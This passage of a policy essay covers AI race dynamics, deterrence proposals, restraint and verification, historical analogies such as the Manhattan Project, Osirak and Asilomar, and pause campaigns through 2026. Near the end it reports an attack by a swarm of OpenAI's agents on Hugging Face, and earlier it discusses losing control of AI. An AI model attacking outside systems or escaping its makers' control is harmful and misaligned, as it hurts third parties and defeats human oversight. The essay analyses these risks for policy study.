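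A single national project would replace several competing companies with one team, and a government could protect its models from foreign spies much better than a company can. But the project would also turn commercial rivalry into military rivalry. In the table above, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 45% to 42% when all capabilities are known.

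Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the case for racing and turn it against itself. If superintelligence could overwhelm any army and disable a country's nuclear deterrent, then China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American programme before it finished. They might choose a limited attack, hoping the United States wouldn't risk a nuclear war over it. The programme could avoid this danger in only three ways:

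- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- It might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

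Foreign spies could also steal the programme's work, which would eliminate its lead. But preventing the theft would give their governments more reason to attack.

A programme that escaped attack could still lose control of its AI. The AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to defeat every rival's army and AI at once, and sudden improvement would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Even if the programme kept control, a few officials or executives would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

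This is a strong reply to anyone who believes that superintelligence would bring military supremacy and that rival governments know it. It is weaker if AGI spreads gradually through many economies, as electricity did, because no state would have such an urgent reason to attack. But in that case there would also be much less reason for a crash programme.

Aschenbrenner expected a clear American lead to make the race less dangerous. He thought that once China saw it couldn't win, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would have to accept. In the race models, a country that can't catch up simply loses, but a country with nuclear weapons could go to war instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China would wait for the offer rather than start a preventive war.

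A crash programme to build AGI could provoke an attack even if it had no chance of succeeding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that, for this to happen, America's adversaries need only perceive its AI development as a severe threat. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. If a crash programme has no chance of building AGI, that is a reason for a government not to start one, since it would risk war for no benefit.

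If a government goes ahead anyway, it can make the programme less reckless. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends agreeing in advance on levels of risk that would halt development, and giving a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Both technical staff and leaders should be able to call an emergency pause. The project should also develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case it concludes that nobody can build AGI safely in time.

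### Threatening to disrupt rival projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also rejects a crash programme, for much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium as well, because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

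"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence instead. It argues that any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disrupt the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that it already describes the position of the great powers. A state that expects its project to be disrupted has little reason to start it, so the result might be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without long negotiations.

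The most obvious criticism is that disruption could escalate into war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what would provoke a response and how far it might go, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a larger attack. They also want large data centres to be far from cities. These measures would make escalation less likely, but they depend on rivals staying calm when each may believe its survival is at stake.

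*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that disruption may only slow a project, and that deterrence becomes unstable if states learn to protect their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that strong protection would add years to construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that states could agree not to attempt it. This reply may hold for the largest data centres, but it is less convincing if better algorithms let a smaller, more easily hidden project do the same work.

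The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, and no clear line separates a bid for dominance from a company improving its chatbot. The state may attack a project that was going to fail, or wait so long that it loses its chance to act. Fear of disruption also gives developers a reason to hide their progress or finish quickly.

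Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could use the threat to demand inspections of each other's projects, which would spare ordinary AI services. But if a state can inspect a rival's project well enough to decide whether to disrupt it, it can probably also tell whether the rival is keeping a treaty. Their objection that nobody could verify a moratorium therefore applies to much of their own proposal. Deterrence's main advantage is that it can begin without anyone's consent. It may be useful as a last resort to back up an agreement, but relying on it instead of an agreement would be dangerous.

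### Displacement, secrecy and lost goodwill

Less dramatic interventions can also shift work to less careful developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of building AGI first and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careless rival has a 40% chance of building it first and a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. If campaigners persuade only the careful developer to stop, and the rival goes on to build AGI, the risk rises to 30%.

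Suppose instead that a law requires the careful developer to test more, which cuts its chance of disaster to 3% but slows it down. If the careless rival ignores the law, the total risk still falls as long as the careful developer keeps at least a 44% chance of winning. Displacement is therefore an objection to rules that slow careful developers a lot and make them only a little safer, and to public pressure that works only on people willing to listen, but it is not a decisive objection to regulation in general.

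Moving abroad is harder for a frontier developer than for a start-up, because frontier development needs enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers. A more realistic danger is that a foreign rival catches up while the leader waits.

Secrecy was one of the main objections in 2012, when the funding of Vicarious led a LessWrong member to ask in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* how to slow such projects. Someone else in the thread asked whether sabotage would ever be justified, and most who answered were firmly against it. One wrote that it "does not scale well", since it might stop one project but not the many that would follow in other countries. It would also drive research underground, where people worried about AGI could no longer see it and might wrongly think the danger had passed.

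A supporter of the idea replied that it was meant to stop one dangerous project just before completion, not to frighten all the others. But nobody would know which project that was. One opponent argued that even its own researchers probably wouldn't know, because they would stop if they knew they were about to build a dangerous AI.

Opponents also thought violence would discredit people who gave the same warning peacefully. They thought the public would see the company as the victim and might "lump everybody warning against risky AGI under the 'terrorist' label". One reader wrote that comments in the conversation itself made LessWrong look slightly more like a dangerous doomsday cult.

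The argument that there are too many projects to stop is weaker today, because only a few well-known developers are at the frontier. The other arguments have become stronger, because governments and investors would quickly rebuild a project they considered vital, probably with much more secrecy, and the people who warn about AGI now have more credibility to lose. Sabotaging a hopeless start-up would do only harm, because the start-up poses almost no risk.

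Lawful interventions can lead to secrecy too. Much of what outsiders know about leading developers comes from the developers' voluntary cooperation. For example, METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic because the company let it in. If developers learn that every embarrassing result leads to a lawsuit or a campaign against them, they may run fewer tests and let in fewer outsiders. Staff who might have raised concerns or refused to work on a reckless project may come to see outside critics as enemies.

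Preserving developers' goodwill is a poor reason to avoid regulation altogether, though, because a developer that cooperates only while nobody restrains it can stop cooperating when it matters most. A better answer is to make openness depend less on goodwill. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring a government project to report dangerous capabilities and give its staff a protected way to dissent, as well as strengthening whistleblower law. Governments could apply the same measures to private companies.

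### Why restraint may still be needed

An unrestrained race could still be dangerous, even if intervention carries these risks. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes the case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He argues that if learning to make each new generation of AI safe takes longer than building it, people will eventually lose control unless they can slow down. He writes that opponents of restraint who admit this could happen are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does.

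He especially wants people to create the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". They can do this before they agree on whether the danger is real, and it doesn't commit them to a pause.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a year's delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, the delay would need to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to future generations. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least a few years. But the calculation assumes that everyone complies and that the delay has no side effects, so any backfire would increase the risk reduction needed.

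Whether rivals can hold back together depends on whether each prefers to hold back when the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI may be more like a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

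To see how much trust this requires, let a world led by your own country be worth 1 and extinction 0. Assume that a world in which neither rushes is worth halfway between a world led by you and one led by the rival, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first. Multiplying these values by the chances of survival gives:

| Value of a world led by the rival | Both hold back | Only you rush | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | Chance that the rival holds back must be at least |
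|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | No chance is high enough |

A government that doesn't much mind who leads needs very little trust in its rival to avoid rushing. One that considers a world led by its rival worthless faces a prisoner's dilemma and will rush even if it is certain the rival won't. Enmity therefore matters here for the same reason as in the race models. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think racing also brings a serious risk of war and tyranny, which makes it less attractive to both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that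 self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Carlsmith acknowledges an important weakness in the stag hunt, which is that a government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous will rush whatever its rival does. Persuading that government of the risk may be more useful than promising restraint. But if both sides see the danger, assuming that the other will cheat can lead it to cheat. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes people who think they might build a machine able to remake the world but would consider it "delusional" to try to coordinate a slowdown.

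### Forms of restraint with fewer side effects

The dangers of displacement, secrecy and recklessness differ greatly between forms of restraint. Carlsmith discusses several:

- Using up a lead: A developer that is ahead spends the extra time on safety. It gives nothing away to its rivals, but it can wait only as long as its lead lasts.
- Dropping out: A developer stops even though others will overtake it. It can still publish safety research that helps everyone, but the remaining developers go on taking risks.
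- National regulation: An independent body has to approve each dangerous step, as aviation regulators approve new aircraft. This slows all the companies in a country together, and they needn't share their secrets with one another.
- International limits: Several countries restrict development and check on each other. This is the best protection against displacement abroad and by far the hardest to arrange.

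Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about the chances of national regulation, but less so than about international limits. He prefers a series of gates to a single long pause, so that developers could continue whenever they showed that the next step was safe enough. The standards could also change if unapproved projects were catching up, which would limit the advantage careless developers gained from breaking the rules.

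Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can say yes or no to a company without building any AI itself. No neutral authority has that role between rival countries, so governments might put all advanced AI into one joint project or let one country enforce the rules by military superiority. Either could end in tyranny. Splitting oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date would reduce the danger. Carlsmith also warns that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries if they restrain only themselves.

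A leader can also give a laggard a reason to accept limits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the pact because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

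### What verification has to reveal

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back is at least one in nine. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be at least one in two. Since nobody knows the real values, it makes sense to aim for much better verification than the example requires.

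Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when weapons are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and aren't closely tied to the rest of the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need unusually large data centres that a country could keep separate from its military systems. Whether it would meet them is less clear now that developers use similar chips to train frontier models and to run them for millions of customers, so inspectors may need to know what a data centre is used for as well as where it is.

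The race models also suggest that inspectors should reveal as little about a country's AI capabilities as they can while still proving compliance. Learning exactly how close a rival is to AGI could tempt a country to cut corners or attack, whereas learning that the rival is keeping within a limit on compute would mostly reassure it.

This becomes difficult when a country wants permission to take the next step. To judge whether the step is safe, inspectors may need to study the country's most valuable algorithms, and some of them may be spying for its rival. Companies can usually trust their own country's regulator to keep such secrets, but Carlsmith sees no easy solution between hostile powers. They could share their algorithms, in which case the leader would lose its advantage, or they could forbid all further steps, which would be simpler to check but harder to maintain.

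Better algorithms also limit how long an agreement can last, because people can develop them without building anything a satellite could see. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers need compute for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Searching every country for hidden algorithmic research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He still thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if they tightened the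 limits as algorithms improved.

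## What happened when governments acted against rival projects that were failing?

Governments have several times taken drastic action in response to a rival's research project that was failing, or was much further from success than they feared. The Allies built an atomic bomb because they thought Germany was building one. In the 1980s, American and European governments spent heavily on computing because of a Japanese project that later missed its goals, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that could hardly have supplied a weapon. None of these rivals was trying to build AGI, but the responses did harm even though the projects had poor prospects. In other cases, scientists and governments held back from a tempting technology and nobody overtook them.

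### The German uranium project

Germany never started an atomic bomb programme, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which compared the German work with what the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had needed. Germany had looked like a dangerous rival because its chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and its army took charge of uranium research as soon as the war began.

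Germany could not have built a bomb from enriched uranium. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used nearly 1% of the country's electricity. Plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, was an easier route, and Germany might just have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a crash programme by mid-1940. But nobody there had worked out how a bomb would explode, a problem that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, largely solved in a few days in 1940. Germany also produced only about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes.

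According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear project, told a military delegation in June 1942 that he was sceptical about building a bomb, and Germany gave up the idea. Reactor research continued. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole wartime project cost 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project.

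Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that American fear of the Germans peaked at about the same time. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as well informed as his own. The assumption was prudent, but it also supported his request for a faster American programme.

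Some better evidence was available in libraries. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. Peierls went through the journals for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. But people could always explain such evidence away. When Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, saw a paper in 1944 that suggested the Germans were far behind, he warned that it might be a deception.

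By the end of 1943, British intelligence had also concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied that while any doubt remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

To counter the German project, Norwegian saboteurs attacked the plant that supplied heavy water for its reactor experiments, and the United States built its own bombs. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Manhattan Project, which had about 125,000 workers at its peak that year, continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos because he thought the project no longer had a purpose, and according to Wellerstein he was the only one who did.

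The target became Japan, which had no atomic bomb that needed to be deterred. Four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In 1942 Fuchs had helped Peierls review the German journals, and neither found much to worry about.

The decision to start the Manhattan Project is hard to fault, because until 1942 the United States and Germany had made similar progress, and even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was terrifying. The decision to continue is harder to defend as a response to Germany. Groves wanted proof that no German bomb existed, which nobody could give him until Germany surrendered, and the project's leaders had not decided in advance what evidence would be enough to stop. A government that starts a crash programme for AGI out of fear of a rival could easily make the same mistake.

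The comparison does not hold for today's frontier developers, because their prospects are much better than Heisenberg's were and anyone can test the models they release. It would be closer if AGI research moved into secret military projects, because each side would then have to guess what the other was doing, as Compton did.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It wanted machines that would reason instead of just calculating, using many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Waseda University's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the core of the design. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist revisiting what he had written ten years earlier, recalled that the project was also supposed to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

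The Fifth Generation project built working parallel computers, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that few customers wanted special machines for logic, and nobody knew how to write down enough knowledge to give a computer common sense. When the project ended, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals", according to a New York Times story reproduced by San José State University. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

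In the early 1980s, many people abroad expected Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to succeed. Japanese companies had just taken much of the world market for memory chips, and computers seemed likely to be next. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead. Feigenbaum, like Compton, worked in the field that would benefit if governments took the warning seriously.

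They did, and several started programmes of their own:

| Programme | Start | Approximate budget | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Better parallel computers and speech recognition, and an experimental driverless vehicle |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years | Joint research by companies and universities, but few successful products |
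| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units for the first five years | Research across borders, technical standards, and some of the work behind the JPEG image format |

Strategic Computing alone cost about 2.4 times as much as the Fifth Generation project, which had helped to provoke it. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an assistant for pilots, and the navy a system for managing battles. The vehicle could follow test roads, but shadows could confuse it. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s. In Britain, Alvey did not save the computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

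These programmes wasted some money but did little harm, and much of the research was useful. They didn't bring AGI noticeably closer. If anything, the disappointment on both sides of the Pacific contributed to the AI winter of the late 1980s.

A similar panic would be more dangerous now. In 1983 the field had not reached what Levin and Maas call the runway, so no amount of money could have produced AGI. Today, extra compute usually produces a more capable model, so a government that overreacted to a weak foreign project could speed up AI a great deal, even if that project failed. Levin and Maas warn against being too reassured by Strategic Computing's failure. If nine crash programmes come too early and the tenth succeeds, people will have been right to take the possibility of success seriously.

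### Osirak

Iraq had wanted a French reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France sold it a research reactor instead, which became known as Osirak. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. The last column here divides them into 6 kg, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb:

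| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 9 months |
| France | 4 kg | 18 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 3 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 6 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, and thought producing enough plutonium for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Iraq would also have had to avoid detection. Making that much plutonium would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day and international inspectors visiting regularly. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

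According to a declassified cable described in Daragahi (2021), *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear*, a French official told American diplomats in July 1980 that France was also irradiating the uranium before shipping it, to make it useless for weapons. France kept this precaution from the Iraqis.

Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb and told his aides so, but he had not built an organisation that could make one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists after the American invasion of 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* quotes her conclusion that Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons was "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam had imprisoned two of the leading scientists, and the war with Iran was using up the country's money. Her policy brief for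 the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, describes the Osirak reactor as a way to gain know-how for a later reactor that inspectors would not see.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed the danger was much closer. Two days after the attack, he said Saddam would have had "three, four, five bombs" within two to four years, according to CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012). But the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence both questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether an attack was wise.

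Israel first asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives while it awaited shipment in France, and they were probably also responsible for the murders of three scientists. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Saddam then released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins and secretly turned to enriching uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimates that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

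Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, argues in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* that such strikes delay a programme for much longer than rebuilding alone would take, because wars and other crises intervene. Another defender, Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter discusses, points out that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it still hadn't mastered when the Gulf War began in 1991.

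Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that enrichment was slower and harder, and calls the raid's effects mixed. But she finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, which was close to success a decade later. Reiter adds that even without the raid, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991, because its scientists had not worked out how to design one.

The critics have the stronger case. The raid closed a route to the bomb that France could have closed by withholding fuel, and Iraq replaced it with one that no supplier or inspector controlled. Yadlin is right that events intervened, but the main one was Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on. It led to a war he lost and brought in inspectors with the power to dismantle his programme. The main uncertainty is whether Saddam would eventually have started a large secret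 programme anyway. If so, the raid probably only brought it forward.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target is. A country with very little nuclear technology may decide rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to do so. Carpenter and Grufman (2011) report in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* that she also warned against using Iraq to predict other cases. If the pattern holds for AI, coercion is most likely to stop the small projects that pose the least danger and to provoke a state that already has a frontier developer.

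An AI project would be harder to destroy by bombing than Osirak, because a reactor is a single building, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours. But frontier AI, like Osirak, depends on foreign suppliers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments may be able to hold a project back by limiting its supply of chips, as France could by limiting Osirak's supply of fuel, without giving the project a reason to hide.

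In all three of these cases governments overestimated a rival, but they can also underestimate one. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Israel overestimated Iraq's programme in 1981, inspectors were shocked in 1991 by how much Iraq had hidden, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that were no longer there. Iraq had never declared the sites that surprised inspectors in 1991, which is a good argument for agreeing on broad inspection rights before a crisis.

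### Restraint that held

Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists many technologies that people have held back from despite being tempted to pursue them. One example is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a species of human gut bacteria. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

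In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for each level of risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

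Historians know of no laboratory that broke the moratorium, but researchers were more tempted to break the later rules once there was more to gain. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, so even if the original worry was unfounded, the seven-month pause did very little harm.

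Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for much longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a few years many countries had banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. There is no binding worldwide treaty against human reproductive cloning, and the United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids it. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

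Part of the explanation is that cloning was dangerous and few people wanted it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and no responsible doctor would accept such a failure rate in people. But the norm against cloning people seems to rest on more than that, since no rush to do it followed when Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. In the same year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had worked in secret and broken a norm that nearly everyone shared. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race followed.

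Restraint can also last when a technology would be very valuable, and it isn't always wise. Grace also cites the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A is a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year.

### Why biology was easier to restrain

The cases differ in ways that help to explain why some governments raced and some scientists held back:

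| Case | Value to those doing the work | Visibility to outsiders | Who could do it | Agreement among scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | Possibly decisive in war | Low | A few great powers | Divided by the war |
| Fifth Generation | Large hoped-for profits | High | A few rich countries | Optimism about AI, with many sceptics |
| Osirak | Military power and prestige | High before the raid, low after it | One state with foreign suppliers | Little influence on the decision |
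| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly scientific, with profits still distant | High | Dozens of laboratories, many with public funding | Broad support for a short pause |
| Human cloning | Low | Low for experiments, higher for a living child | Many skilled laboratories | Almost unanimous opposition |
| Frontier AI | Very large profits and possible military advantage | High for data centres, low for algorithms | A few leading companies and more followers | Deep disagreement about the danger |

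Money is the most obvious obstacle to repeating Asilomar. Scientists agreed on the rules before Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, and funders could make safety a condition of most biologists' grants. Frontier AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue and investors who expect much more, and most don't need public grants. Governments would have to write laws or control chips to have the same influence over them.

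Rivalry matters at least as much. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a colleague, but few people thought the colleague's success would be a disaster. In the race models, such low enmity makes caution much easier. The United States and China are more like the wartime powers, since each may think the other's success would threaten its security.

Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than could clone an embryo, which makes restrictions on AI easier to enforce. These organisations' data centres are also hard to hide, at least until better algorithms make such large ones unnecessary.

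Scientific agreement is harder to judge. Berg's letter was persuasive partly because its signers were asking to delay their own experiments, and Dario Amodei's call to slow AI is somewhat persuasive for the same reason. But the biologists broadly agreed about which experiments to delay, while AI researchers still disagree about whether today's methods can lead to AGI. The biologists also knew how to end their pause. They could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory and allow riskier work when the precautions held. AI researchers have no equally trusted way to show that a system more capable than its makers is safe, so it would be harder to decide from evidence when to end a pause in AI.

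## What have attempts to slow AI achieved, and what would the current proposals do?

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) says the organisers did not want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

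No developer paused. OpenAI came closest when Sam Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so he was probably describing OpenAI's existing schedule. During the six months, Google was training its Gemini models and Musk founded xAI. By March 2024 both Google and Anthropic had released models that roughly matched GPT-4. A real pause would also have let them catch up while OpenAI stood still, so OpenAI had the most to lose by agreeing.

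The organisers claimed that the letter had succeeded in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed out that, since the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks and the White House had called emergency meetings. Six months later, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) credited the letter with starting a global debate about whether to halt giant AI experiments.

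The letter's influence is easiest to trace in Europe. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with their own open letter. They shared some of its concerns, promised rules designed for very powerful models, and asked for a world summit on AI. The final Act contains such rules, with the strictest applying to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Britain hosted a summit in November 2023. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

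Pew Research Center also found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But ChatGPT came out just before the first survey and spread quickly before the second, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the letter. The letter probably hastened some laws and made extinction a respectable subject for politicians, but there is no sign that it delayed any model.

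### The turn in 2026

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.

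By then people could point to an actual incident, the attack described earlier by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks and adding security controls. The security failure had led to a pause, which 30,000 signatures had not, though it was much shorter than the one the signatories wanted and only one company took part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought that companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

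In September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought a pause in 2023 would have been premature, but the faster pace of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and proposed three steps:

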